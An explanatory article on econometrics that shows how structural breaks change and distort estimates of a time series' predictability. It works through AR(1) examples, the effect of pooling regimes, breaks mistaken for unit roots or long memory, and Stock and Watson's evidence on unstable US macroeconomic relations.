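# Structural breaks and estimated predictability: how a regime change invalidates past estimates, and how to re-estimate

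## Predictability profiles and structural breaks: the basic ideas

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as monthly unemployment or daily rainfall. A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the series. Econometricians worry about breaks mainly because they ruin forecasts. A model fitted to data from before a break still reflects the old parameters. Estimates of how predictable a series is, and how far ahead, have the same weakness because they also come from past data. After a break, they describe the old process, and few observations of the new one are available.

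US productivity growth is a well-known example of a structural break. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, finds a single break, most likely in the early 1970s, that roughly halved steady-state growth. A forecaster in 1975 therefore had decades of data on the old growth rate and perhaps two or three years on the new one, and did not yet know that the rate had changed.

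### The vocabulary

A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time, as with repeated rolls of one die but not a child's height. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* distinguishes a strong version, in which the joint distribution of any set of values stays the same over time, from the version in everyday use, which requires only a constant mean, a constant variance and an autocovariance that does not depend on time. Stationarity matters because, as the textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* points out, forecasters have to assume that something stays constant, even if it is only the slope of a straight line they are extending.

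Autocorrelation at lag h is the correlation between a series and its value h steps later. If warm days tend to follow warm days, daily temperature has positive autocorrelation at lag one. Autocovariance is the same quantity before it is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The simplest model with this feature is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

$$Y_t = c + \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random shock with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\phi$, which lies between −1 and 1, is the persistence of the series. With $\phi = 0.5$, a shock of 8 units adds 4 units one step later, then 2, then 1. The long-run mean is $c/(1-\phi)$, the long-run variance is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, and the autocorrelation at lag h is $\phi^h$.

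The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) scores forecasts by averaging the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so errors of 1, −2 and 3 give an MSFE of about 4.7. Log loss scores forecasts that state probabilities. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, measured in nats. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain has a log loss of 0.22 nats if it rains and 1.61 nats if it stays dry.

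Entropy, written H, is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true distribution, so it measures uncertainty. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, and it is zero when the two are independent (Latham and Roudi, 2009, *Mutual information*). For example, two tosses of a fair coin share no information, while a toss and a photograph of how it landed share ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

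### Predictability, one horizon at a time

Suppose it rains on half of all days in some town, and each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.8. A forecaster who ignores today's weather gives rain a 50% chance every day and has a log loss of 0.693 nats. A forecaster who uses today's weather gives an 80% chance that tomorrow will be the same. This forecaster's loss is 0.223 nats when the weather repeats and 1.609 when it changes, for an average of 0.500. The gain of 0.193 nats equals the mutual information between today's weather and tomorrow's, which is the largest average gain any forecast can get from today's weather alone.

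This holds in general. Write $\mathcal{I}_t$ for the information set, meaning the data the forecaster declares to be available at time t. The expected log loss of any forecast has two parts. One is the entropy that remains once $\mathcal{I}_t$ is known. The other is a penalty for the distance between the forecast and the true conditional distribution (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is never negative and vanishes only when the forecast is exactly right. The best possible forecast therefore pays just the remaining entropy, while the unconditional forecast, which ignores $\mathcal{I}_t$, pays the full entropy of the outcome. With X standing for the outcome $Y_{t+h}$ and I for mutual information, the difference between them is

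$$H(X) - H(X \mid \mathcal{I}_t) = I(X;\mathcal{I}_t)$$

Under log loss, the largest possible gain over the unconditional forecast at horizon h equals the mutual information between the outcome and the information set. The climate scientist Timothy DelSole established this identity in 2004. Catt (2026) credits him in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* and works out what the identity implies for forecasting practice. The equality holds exactly only for log loss; for other loss functions, mutual information gives at best a bound.

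The predictability profile is this quantity as a function of h. Catt calls it the forecastability profile and writes it F(h). For the rainy town it runs 0.193, 0.066 and 0.024 nats at one, two and three days ahead. When the variables are jointly Gaussian, the profile takes a simple form:

$$F(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - R_h^2)$$

$R_h^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the best forecast explains, so the MSFE is $1 - R_h^2$ times the variance. An $R_h^2$ of 0.64 means the MSFE is 36% of the variance, and it corresponds to 0.51 nats. This relation connects the profile to the rest of the forecasting literature, which mostly uses squared errors.

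In a Gaussian AR(1), $R_h^2 = \phi^{2h}$. Only the persistence enters: DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, derive the same formula and note that the variance of the shocks drops out. With $\phi = 0.3$ the profile starts at 0.047 nats and is already down to 0.004 at the second step. With $\phi = 0.95$ it starts at 1.16 nats and still stands at 0.22 ten steps ahead. (Catt's text puts this second profile above 0.5 nats through h = 10, which does not follow from the formula.)

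The profile need not fall steadily. Catt's example is a monthly series with an annual cycle,

$$Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 0.8\,Y_{t-12} - 0.4\,Y_{t-13} + \varepsilon_t$$

and a forecaster who knows only the current value. Predictability is 0.14 nats one month ahead. It drops to about 0.0004 near h = 6, where the short-run dependence has died out and the annual dependence has not yet come in. At h = 12 it returns, at roughly half a nat (Catt gives 0.49, the formula 0.51), and smaller peaks follow at two and three years.

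The valley at six months depends as much on the information set as on the series. If the forecaster sees the last thirteen values instead of one, the data include the value from a year before the month being forecast, and the Gaussian formula gives about 0.51 nats at h = 6, the same as at h = 12. Catt stresses that a profile belongs to a series and an information set together, and that adding data can raise the true profile but never lower it. He describes the gain from the extra lags as largest at the seasonal horizons, but in this calculation it is largest elsewhere, because at h = 12 the current value alone already provides nearly all the information.

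Forecasters can use a profile to decide which horizons are worth modelling. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) calls the horizons at which F(h) exceeds a chosen threshold the "informative horizon set". In its schematic monthly example, the set contains horizons 1 to 4 and 11 to 13. A forecaster who stopped at the first uninformative horizon, five months, would miss the predictability that returns at around one year. A profile that is wrong because the process has changed would similarly lead forecasters to focus on the wrong horizons.

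### Why a profile in h alone assumes stationarity

Mutual information is a property of a joint distribution, here that of the data at time t and the outcome at t + h. We observe only one draw from that distribution for each t, so estimating mutual information requires pooling pairs from many dates and treating them as draws from a single distribution. Stationarity justifies this pooling and also lets us write F(h) without a date.

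The identity does not require stationarity. Catt notes that it holds separately at every combination of date and horizon, so a non-stationary series still has a profile, but one indexed by t as well as h. There is then very little data from which to estimate today's profile.

People estimate profiles on non-stationary series anyway. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, does so for 47,992 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, many of which have no constant level. He states that the profiles measure dependence in the training window, including any trend, and not a property of an underlying stationary process. He argues that a trend is real structure that forecasters of levels can use. That seems right as long as the trend continues beyond the window, but after a break it may not.

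Non-stationarity also affects the profile's baseline, the unconditional distribution over which it measures gains. DelSole and Tippett show that this baseline becomes problematic when the climate itself can change. Geological evidence suggests that local temperatures have shifted by as much as 10 °C within ten years, so an unconditional distribution that covers every climate compatible with the physical laws is much broader than the distribution of weather in recent decades. Against that baseline, the weather tomorrow and even next year would count as predictable for as long as the forecast rules out a shift in climate.

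DelSole and Tippett propose a different baseline, a forecast made from some finite time in the past, say thirty years ago. Processes much slower than thirty years are nearly the same in this baseline and in the current forecast, so they cancel out and leave the predictability of the faster ones. The predictability measured in nats therefore depends on how much of the past the "unconditional" distribution takes into account.

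### Breaks, outliers, drifts and recurring regimes

Hansen (2012), in the forecasting lectures *Structural Breaks*, models a break as a regression whose coefficients change at a break date. The periods before and after the break, when the parameters are constant, are called regimes. In an AR(1), a break can change the intercept c, the persistence $\phi$ or the shock variance $\sigma^2$. A change in c alone moves the long-run mean, and forecasters call any break that does this a location shift. Hansen notes that a change in $\sigma^2$ alone need not affect point forecasts, but it does change how wide the forecast intervals should be.

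An outlier is one or a few unusual observations from a process whose parameters have not changed. For example, a strike cuts a factory's output for a month, and then production returns to normal. The right response is to distrust that month and keep the earlier data, which would be suspect after a break. But outliers and breaks can look alike at first. In an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.95$, a single large shock still has 60% of its effect ten steps later, so someone watching those ten steps could easily mistake the shock for a change in the mean.

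In a gradual drift, such as the slow response of a climate to rising greenhouse gas concentrations, the parameters move a little in every period, so there is no date at which to split the sample. Hansen's lectures list these "continuous breaks" beside single and multiple ones, and drift and breaks can also be hard to distinguish in data. Shocks to a series with $\phi = 1$ (a unit root) permanently change its level, so the level wanders, and over a short record it can resemble a stable trend with a break. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish a unit root from a trend with a break among the three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years in the econometrics of structural change.

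A recurring regime ends and later returns, as with droughts that last a decade or longer. Day-to-day weather presumably behaves differently during these droughts, so data from the previous one become useful again when the next one starts. Data from before a permanent break do not. If switching between wet and dry periods follows stable probabilities, as regime switching does in James Hamilton's 1989 model, the whole process can be stationary and have a single predictability profile. The onset of a drought is then part of the process rather than a structural break. A forecaster who has seen only one switch usually cannot tell whether the old regime will return, so whether to call the switch a break or a change of regime is partly a judgement about the future.

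### The problem as Catt states it

Suppose the probability of a repeat in the rainy-town example falls permanently from 0.8 to 0.6. It still rains on half of all days, so average rainfall stays the same, but the information today's weather gives about tomorrow's drops from 0.193 nats to 0.020. A forecaster who relies on the old profile and keeps giving a repeat an 80% chance now has an average log loss of 0.778 nats a day. That is worse than the 0.693 of someone who ignores today's weather and always forecasts a 50% chance of rain.

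Catt devotes two sentences to how regime shifts affect estimated predictability. He writes that they alter the dependence structure and can "render previously estimated forecastability profiles unrepresentative". He adds that reliable re-estimation may then need substantial data from after the shift, so predictability should be interpreted locally. He cites two sources for the effect on dependence: Michael Clements and David Hendry's 1998 book *Forecasting Economic Time Series*, a standard work on why economic forecasts fail, and Hamilton's 1989 article. He gives no source for the point about re-estimation and doesn't say how much data is substantial, which depends partly on the estimator's accuracy.

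In his conclusion, Catt lists the behaviour of the profile under non-stationarity and regime change among the open extensions of the theory. In his study of the M4 series, he leaves to future work the idea of monitoring profiles over time as an early warning of structural change.

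## How a break changes predictability, and what a sample spanning it measures

A structural break can change how predictable a series is, and it can also distort an estimate of predictability computed from data on both sides of the break. These effects are largely separate. For example, a shift in the mean does not change a series' true predictability, but it can make pure noise look predictable many steps ahead.

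### Which breaks change the true profile

In a Gaussian AR(1), a shift in the mean alone leaves the predictability profile unchanged, because adding a constant to a variable does not alter the information it shares with other variables. Forecasts that still return to the old mean will be biased, but today's value carries as much information about tomorrow's as before.

A change in the variance of the shocks also does not change the profile in the long run. If the standard deviation of the shocks doubles, the variance of the series and the MSFE of the best forecast both eventually quadruple, so $R_h^2$ returns to its old value. But the variance of the series takes time to adjust. With $\phi = 0.9$, one-step predictability is 0.83 nats before the change. It falls to 0.36 nats for the first value after the change, because the current value still reflects the old, smaller shocks, while the next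 shock is drawn with the larger standard deviation. By the fifth value it has recovered to 0.68 nats. During this adjustment the profile needs a date as well as a horizon, as Catt advises for non-stationary series.

The old model can fail even when the profile is unchanged. A forecaster who keeps the old variance after the shocks have doubled will issue forecast distributions that are much too narrow, and so loses 0.81 of the 0.83 nats available per one-step forecast.

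A change in the seasonal pattern affects predictability at some horizons and not others. In Catt's monthly example, the seasonal coefficient is 0.8 and the month-to-month persistence is 0.5. Suppose the seasonal coefficient falls to 0.3 while the persistence stays the same. For a forecaster who sees only the current value, predictability twelve months ahead drops from 0.51 nats to 0.05, while one month ahead it stays at 0.14. This forecaster's one-month errors would even shrink, because the series as a whole now varies less, so checking short-range accuracy would not reveal that twelve-month forecasts had stopped being useful. For a forecaster who sees the last thirteen values, one-month predictability also falls, from 0.65 nats to 0.19, because last year's data had been helping at short horizons too.

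### A worked example: persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5

The AR(1) profile depends only on the persistence $\phi$, so any change in $\phi$ changes the profile. Suppose the shocks have variance 1 and $\phi$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The variance of the series falls from 5.26 to 1.33, and F(1) falls from 0.83 to 0.14 nats. If a forecaster counts a horizon as usable when the profile exceeds 0.05 nats, eleven horizons are usable before the break and only one after it.

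The table compares the two profiles. It also gives the MSFE of three forecasts once the series has settled into the new regime: the best possible forecast, the old model's forecast, and the new regime's mean.

| Steps ahead | Profile before (nats) | Profile after (nats) | MSFE, best forecast | MSFE, old model | MSFE, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
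| 3 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.33 |

At two steps, the old model multiplies the current value by 0.9² = 0.81, while the right multiplier is now 0.5² = 0.25. The best forecast has an MSFE of 1.25. The wrong multiplier adds (0.81 − 0.25)² × 1.33 = 0.42, for a total of 1.67. Someone who ignores the data and always forecasts the mean gets 1.33. More generally, write $\phi_0$ for the old persistence, $\phi_1$ for the new one and V for the new variance. The old model's MSFE is then

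$$V\left(1 + \phi_0^{2h} - 2\phi_0^h\phi_1^h\right)$$

and it exceeds V, the MSFE of the mean, whenever $\phi_0^h > 2\phi_1^h$. Here that happens at every horizon except the first.

Even at one step, the old model achieves only about a quarter of the available predictability, or 0.037 of 0.144 nats. Catt calls this share the exploitation ratio, and for the old model it is negative from two steps on. The errors are larger still just after the break, because the series enters the new regime with values from the old one's wider range. The old model's two-step forecast made at the break date has an expected squared error of 2.90.

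If the break is reversed, so that $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the old profile has one usable horizon and the true profile has eleven. The old model never does worse than the mean here, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Five steps ahead, the best forecast removes 35% of the variance and the old model removes less than 4%. A forecaster who relied on the old profile would not attempt a five-step forecast, because the profile is 0.0005 nats at that horizon.

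Forecasters who keep the old model after persistence falls make visibly bad forecasts. If persistence rises instead, they miss an opportunity to forecast better five steps ahead, and their one-step forecast errors may not reveal it.

### Pooling two regimes

Forecasters often do not know that a break has occurred, and so they estimate from the whole record. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, worked out what the sample autocovariance then measures. Suppose two regimes take up shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of a long sample, each with a constant mean. The sample autocovariance at lag k tends to

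$$r_1\gamma_1(k) + r_2\gamma_2(k) + r_1r_2(\mu_2 - \mu_1)^2$$

where $\gamma_1(k)$ and $\gamma_2(k)$ are the autocovariances within the regimes, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their means.

The last term arises because the estimator subtracts a single overall mean from data that have two different means. If the mean went up, observations from before the break lie below the overall mean by $r_2(\mu_2-\mu_1)$ on average, and later ones lie above it by $r_1(\mu_2-\mu_1)$. Two observations a few steps apart nearly always come from the same regime, so their average offsets from the overall mean have the same sign and a positive product. Averaging these products over the sample gives $r_1r_2(\mu_2-\mu_1)^2$, which the term adds at every lag.

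In the persistence example the means are equal and the last term is zero. The autocovariances at lag one are 4.74 in the old regime and 0.67 in the new one. With equal halves, the pooled autocorrelation is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 4.74 + 0.5 \times 0.67}{0.5 \times 5.26 + 0.5 \times 1.33} \approx 0.82$$

The result is higher than 0.7, the midpoint between 0.9 and 0.5, because each regime counts in proportion to the variance it contributes, and the old regime contributes 80% of the total. When 90% of the data come from after the break, the remaining 10% still supply 30% of the variance. The pooled autocorrelation is then 0.62, which overestimates the new regime's persistence of 0.5 by about a quarter.

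Longer lags are affected more. With equal halves, the pooled autocorrelation at lag h is $0.80 \times 0.9^h + 0.20 \times 0.5^h$. The new regime's term becomes negligible within a few lags, so almost all the autocorrelation measured at longer lags comes from the old regime. Under the Gaussian formula and the 0.05-nat standard, the correct number of usable horizons for the new regime is one, but the pooled sample gives nine with equal halves and three when 90% of the data is post-break.

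The order of the regimes does not affect the calculation. If $\phi$ had risen from 0.5 to 0.9, equal halves would again give 0.82, but that would be close to the current value. This helps explain a result in Kruse's *Forecasting autoregressive time series under changing persistence* (2010). For each of several breaks, he simulated 5,000 series of 150 observations, with the break between 30% and 70% of the way through each series, and compared seven forecasting strategies. When $\phi$ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, forecasters who allowed for the break could cut the MSFE by around 25% relative to an AR(1) fitted to the full sample. When $\phi$ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, none of the other strategies beat the full-sample model.

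The pooled coefficient of 0.82 would raise the one-step MSFE by about 14% after the fall but only about 3% after the rise, so discarding half the data after the rise would gain little. This cannot be the whole explanation, because for a milder rise, from 0.7 to 0.9, Kruse found that strategies allowing for a break did best, even though the pooled coefficient is also close to the new value in that case.

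### White noise that looks predictable

A location shift can produce autocorrelation in a sample even when neither regime has any. Suppose a series consists of independent draws with standard deviation 1, and its mean rises by 2 halfway through the sample. Within each half, the autocovariance is zero at every nonzero lag. The last term in the formula is ½ × ½ × 2² = 1, and the pooled variance is 1 + 1 = 2. The sample autocorrelation is therefore close to 0.5 at every nonzero lag that is short compared with the sample.

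The sample autocorrelation eventually declines, because at longer lags more pairs of observations straddle the break and contribute negative products. In a series of 200 observations the decline is slow, with an expected autocorrelation of about 0.49 at lag one and still above 0.4 at lag ten.

Under the Gaussian formula, an autocorrelation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.14 nats of predictability. An AR(1) with $\phi = 0.5$ has this much one step ahead and almost none three steps ahead. The shifted white noise appears to have 0.14 nats at every short horizon, although its true predictability is zero at every horizon.

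Because the last term is a square, a neglected mean shift makes the sample autocovariances too high whether the mean went up or down. Standard tests do not protect against this. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) reports simulations in which the Box test, a common check for autocorrelation, has an uncontrolled rate of false alarms when the mean shifts. The paper develops an alternative test that separates the autocorrelation of the noise from the shifts. Even with this test, inference remains difficult when the stretches between shifts are short.

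### Breaks mistaken for unit roots

The autocorrelation approaches 1 as the shift grows. In the white-noise example, it is 0.8 for a shift of four standard deviations and 0.96 for a shift of ten. An economist could reasonably suspect that such a series has a unit root. Casini and colleagues credit Perron with showing in 1990 that a level shift biases the estimated autoregressive coefficient towards 1.

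This became an important question in macroeconomics in the 1980s. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser reported in 1982 that they could not reject a unit root in US output and many other series. If output has a unit root, a recession permanently lowers the forecast of output. If output instead fluctuates around a stable trend, forecasters should expect it to return to that trend after a recession.

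Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that researchers using unit root tests had mistaken breaks for persistence. Suppose output is stationary around a trend whose slope changes once. Output will then stay above a single fitted straight line for long stretches and below it for others, which looks like the behavior of a series with a unit root. Perron showed that standard tests cannot reject the unit root in this case even in an infinitely long sample, because the single line fits a longer sample just as badly.

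He then derived tests that allow for one change in the trend. He allowed a drop in level at the 1929 crash for the Nelson–Plosser data and a change in slope after 1973 for postwar quarterly output. With these tests he rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14 Nelson–Plosser series and for postwar output. On his account, the crash and the 1973 oil price shock were the only shocks with lasting effects.

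The main objection concerns how Perron chose the break dates. He treated 1929 and 1973 as known in advance, but he and everyone else had picked them after seeing what happened. A series with a unit root wanders, so it will usually contain some stretch that looks like a broken trend. If a researcher picks that stretch and tests as if the date had been fixed beforehand, the test will reject the unit root too easily. *Aggregate output dynamics in the twentieth century* (Cheung, 1994) attributes this criticism to Lawrence Christiano, who published it in 1992.

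Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, repeated Perron's analysis with a test that estimates the break date and accounts for the search for that date. They found less evidence against the unit root than Perron had. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, records the outcome as mixed, because the evidence against a unit root became weaker for many series but stronger for several, including industrial production and both nominal and real GNP.

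Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock also developed tests with an unknown break date, in *Recursive and sequential tests of the unit root and trend break hypotheses* (1992). Cheung applied these to output per person in the G7 countries from 1900 to 1990. The standard test did not reject a unit root for any of the seven, but after allowing for breaks he concluded that output in all of them fluctuates around a shifting trend. He placed the shift in the recovery from the Depression for Britain, Canada and the United States, and in the period after the Second World War for the other four. His conclusion seems somewhat too confident, because in the version of the test that allows a change of slope at an estimated date, the unit-root statistic is significant at the 5% level only for Canada and the United States.

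The objection to Perron's break dates weakens his conclusions about particular series, but a neglected break still pushes estimated persistence towards one. It remains hard to tell from a single history whether this has happened.

### Breaks mistaken for long memory

Long memory lies between an AR(1), whose autocorrelations decay exponentially, and a unit root process, whose shocks never fade. The autocorrelations of a stationary long-memory series decay in proportion to $k^{2d-1}$, where k is the lag and d is between 0 and ½. With d = 0.3, the autocorrelation at lag 100 is about 16% of its value at lag one, compared with about 0.003% in an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.9$. Econometricians write I(d) for a series with memory parameter d, so an ordinary short-memory series is I(0) and a unit root series is I(1).

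The sample autocorrelations of the shifted white noise stay high over many lags, as they would with long memory. If the long memory were real, the profile would have a long tail, and forecasts far ahead would be worth making. Casini and colleagues point out that their formula produces this appearance in general, because at long lags the autocovariances within the regimes vanish and only the constant from the difference in means is left. Thomas Mikosch and Cătălin Stărică used a similar result in 2004 to explain apparent long memory in the volatility of financial returns.

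Diebold and Inoue (2001), in *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, showed that the confusion can persist even in very large samples, as long as breaks are rare. In their simplest model, the mean follows a random walk that moves in each period only with a small probability p, and each shift is permanent. They measure memory by how fast the variance of a running total grows with the sample size T. For an I(d) series, this variance grows like $T^{2d+1}$.

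The running total of the shifts has a variance proportional to pT. If the break probability p shrinks in proportion to $T^{2d-2}$ as the sample grows, this variance grows like $T^{2d-1}$, the rate for an I(d − 1) series. The mean is the running total of the shifts, and summing raises the order by one, so the mean behaves like an I(d) series. For d = ½, p must be proportional to 1/T, so the expected number of breaks does not depend on the sample length.

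Collecting more data does not make breaks rarer. The working-paper version, *Long Memory and Structural Change* (1999), calls the assumption that it does a thought experiment, and tests its relevance with simulations in which p is fixed. One set had 10,000 series of 1,000 observations each. The mean shifted with probability 0.001 per period, so a typical series had one break. The shifts and the noise both had a standard deviation of 1. A standard test at the 5% level rejected d = 0 in 52% of the series and d = 1 in 54%. With 5,000 observations, it rejected d = 0 in 98% and d = 1 in 46%. Strictly, d = 1 is correct because the shifts are permanent, but a researcher would often have rejected both values and settled on a fraction between them.

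The rejection rates for d = 0 overstate the effect somewhat. With 1,000 observations and a break probability of 0.0001, most series had no break, but the test still rejected d = 0 in 15% of cases, three times the nominal rate. This excess is far too small to explain rejection rates of 52% or 98%.

Clive Granger and Namwon Hyung independently reached a similar conclusion. Their discussion paper, *Occasional Structural Breaks and Long Memory* (1999), covers the case in which p is proportional to 1/T. The published article, *Occasional structural breaks and long memory* (2004), also compares the two explanations on the absolute daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, a standard example of apparent long memory. A model with occasional breaks fitted marginally better than an I(d) model. A difference this small is weak evidence for either explanation, and is about what we would expect if the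 two are hard to tell apart.

### Tests that try to separate breaks from memory

Long memory can also be mistaken for structural breaks. A series with long memory drifts away from its mean for long periods, and a procedure that looks for breaks will find some even when there are none. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on forecasting electricity demand, proves this for the case where the number of breaks is chosen with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against a penalty for extra parameters. If a series has long memory but no breaks, and the BIC is computed as if deviations from the mean were white noise, the probability of finding at least one break tends to 1 as the sample grows.

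A false break improves the fit by an amount of order $n^{2d}$, where n is the number of observations and d is the memory parameter, while the penalty grows only like log n. For d = 0.3 and n = 1,000, the improvement is of order 63 and the penalty of order 7. Since breaks inflate estimates of d and memory inflates the estimated number of breaks, the paper estimates both together. Its procedure finds the best breaks for a given d, re-estimates d with those breaks, and repeats until neither changes.

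*On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* (2006), by István Berkes and colleagues, notes that most tests for long memory reject when the mean changes, and many tests for changes in the mean reject when there is long memory. A rejection by either kind of test therefore does little to show which is present. Berkes and colleagues make a short-memory series with a change in mean the null hypothesis and long memory the alternative. The researcher estimates the most likely date of the change, splits the series there, and checks whether the parts still drift more than a short-memory series would.

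Katsumi Shimotsu proposed a check in 2006 that also splits the sample. According to *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration* (2025), genuine long memory gives stable estimates of the memory parameter d across subsamples. If d is positive in the full sample but falls to zero in the parts, level shifts are the more likely cause. The shifted white noise shows why this works, since its autocorrelation is 0.5 over the whole sample and zero within each half. Another test, from 2008, uses temporal aggregation. Summing daily values into weekly ones should leave d unchanged if the long memory is genuine, but not if it is spurious.

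None of these is a general solution. Berkes and colleagues' null hypothesis, for example, covers only one kind of non-stationarity, and a series could have another. *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market* (2015) states that no universal test can determine whether apparent long memory is an artefact of some unknown form of non-stationarity. Subsample checks also need enough data in each part, and a forecaster doesn't have that soon after a break.

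### Whether persistence from level shifts is usable

The distinction between structural change and long memory may matter less than these tests suggest. Diebold and Inoue warn against concluding that structural change produces "spurious" long memory. They argue that when breaks are rare, the two are effectively different labels for the same phenomenon, and long memory may be a convenient description for tasks such as prediction even if the true process has structural change. A later review, *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022), repeats the point for the settings Diebold and Inoue studied.

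*A Source of Long Memory in Volatility*, by Hyung, Poon and Granger, compares forecasts of S&P 500 volatility. Models with structural breaks did best if the forecaster knew the future breaks. Otherwise, long-memory models did best for horizons of ten days or more, and a short-memory model did best for shorter ones. The long-memory result makes sense if volatility keeps moving between levels at unpredictable times, because the current level will probably last a while and a long-memory model captures that without dating any breaks.

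Catt defends estimating profiles on the raw levels of the M4 series on similar grounds, arguing that a trend is structure forecasters can use. He adds that removing the trend would mean measuring the predictability of a different quantity. He acknowledges that his measure partly reflects trend and the persistence of the level, as well as stationary dependence.

Catt's results give the argument some support. An exponential smoothing model's median error was 29% lower on the tenth of series with the highest estimated dependence than on the tenth with the lowest, and a neural network's was 37% lower. He measured these errors on data he had not used for the estimates, so dependence in levels evidently carried over into the following eighteen months for many series. The relation is weak for individual series, with rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.13. An average over 47,992 series also does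 not show that the estimates are reliable for those whose level shifted in the training data.

In the white-noise example, suppose the shift is over and the mean will stay at its new value. A forecaster who always predicts the whole-sample average has an MSFE of 2. One who fits an autoregression to the whole sample predicts a value halfway between that average and the latest observation, and has an MSFE of 1.5. The ratio of these MSFEs corresponds exactly to the pooled sample's apparent predictability of 0.14 nats. So the estimated predictability is real in the sense that it measures the gain from using the latest observation as a clue to which regime the series is in.

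But a forecaster who already knows that the mean has shifted can predict the new mean, which gives an MSFE of 1, and the latest observation cannot improve on that. The pooled profile measures gains over a forecast that mixes both regimes, which nobody should be using after the shift. DelSole and Tippett raised the same problem with baselines for a changing climate.

Catt's defence therefore holds when a trend continues, and Diebold and Inoue's holds when the level keeps shifting as it has before. Neither covers a single shift that is over. If persistence comes from such a shift, estimating persistence on levels will lead forecasters to work on horizons where there is nothing to predict.

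Casini and colleagues show that local estimates largely avoid this problem. They compute the autocovariance within a short window, subtracting that window's own mean. The estimate converges to the true local autocovariance if the window contains no break or if the break is very close to its edge. A break nearer the middle causes the same kind of bias as before, but only in the few windows that contain it. For the shifted white noise, a window entirely in the second half would give an autocorrelation near zero, which is correct as long as the mean stays the same.

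## Evidence that predictability has changed in real series

Econometricians have found many relations that improved forecasts in one period and stopped doing so in the next. Sometimes the process changed. In other cases the relation never existed, and the predictor fit the past by luck, as some will when a researcher tries enough of them. Forecasters often find it hard to tell which happened from the forecasting record alone. They should re-estimate the relation only if the process changed, because a lucky fit leaves nothing to re-estimate.

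### Thousands of US macroeconomic relations

Stock and Watson (1994; final version 1996), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, limited the role of luck by testing every pair in a broad set of series instead of picking promising ones. They used 76 monthly US series, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money, mostly from January 1959 to December 1993. Using each series to predict each of the other 75 gives 5,700 relations. For each relation, they regressed the predicted series on six of its own lags and six lags of the predictor, and tested whether the coefficients had stayed constant.

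One test rejected constant coefficients at the 10% level in over 70% of the relations, and a version robust to changes in the shock variance did so in almost 60%. A test for a single break at an unknown date also rejected in about 60%. If the coefficients had all been constant, each test should have rejected in roughly 10%. Many of the estimated break dates fell in 1974–75 and 1980–81. Tests sensitive to shifts in the mean rarely rejected, so such shifts were probably not the main problem in these data, which were mostly growth rates or changes.

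Some of this instability probably has little to do with the predictors. For five of the seven price series, the break test rejected stability in all 75 relations in which that series was the outcome. A change in inflation's own persistence is a more plausible explanation than 75 separate changes in the predictors' effects, because it would affect every one of those regressions. Tests on single series are consistent with this explanation. They rejected stability at the 5% level for half of the 76 series, including every interest rate and inflation series.

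Other cases do seem to involve the predictor. Oil prices were a significant predictor over the full sample for only 23% of the other series, but the break test rejected stability in 61% of those relations. Stock and Watson suggest that such predictors may have worked only in some periods. The oil figures are suggestive at best, because changes in the outcome's own dynamics could also have caused some of these rejections.

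### Why adaptive models gained so little

If instability is this common, models that adapt to it should forecast better. Stock and Watson compared 16 models on one-month-ahead forecasts for the 180 months from January 1979. Half the models used only a series' own past, and the other half added a predictor. Some kept their coefficients fixed after 1978, some re-estimated them each month on all the data so far, some used only the latest 10 or 20 years of data, and some let the coefficients drift.

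A fixed model or one re-estimated on all the data had the lowest mean squared forecast error in 57% of the 5,700 pairs. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were best in only 10%, usually by a small margin. Adaptive models did about equally well whether or not a test had detected instability before 1979.

Estimation error probably explains much of this. Estimating k coefficients from n observations raises the MSFE by a fraction of roughly k/n. The two-variable models have 13 coefficients, so estimation error adds about 11% with the latest 120 months and an average of about 4% with all the data. Discarding the old data therefore lowers the MSFE only if the break would otherwise add more than about 7%. A break in the middle of a 420-month sample can add less than that and still be easy to detect.

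In the most favourable 0.1% of pairs, a model with slowly drifting coefficients cut the MSFE by at least 40% relative to a simple autoregression re-estimated on all the data.

Stock and Watson also found that the predictor was statistically significant in 58% of the relations, but adding it improved out-of-sample forecasts in only 38%. Allowing for false positives and for a test that detects three quarters of real relations, they calculate that about 74% of the predictors had some true effect. They take the gap between 74% and 38% as a sign that many effects did not last.

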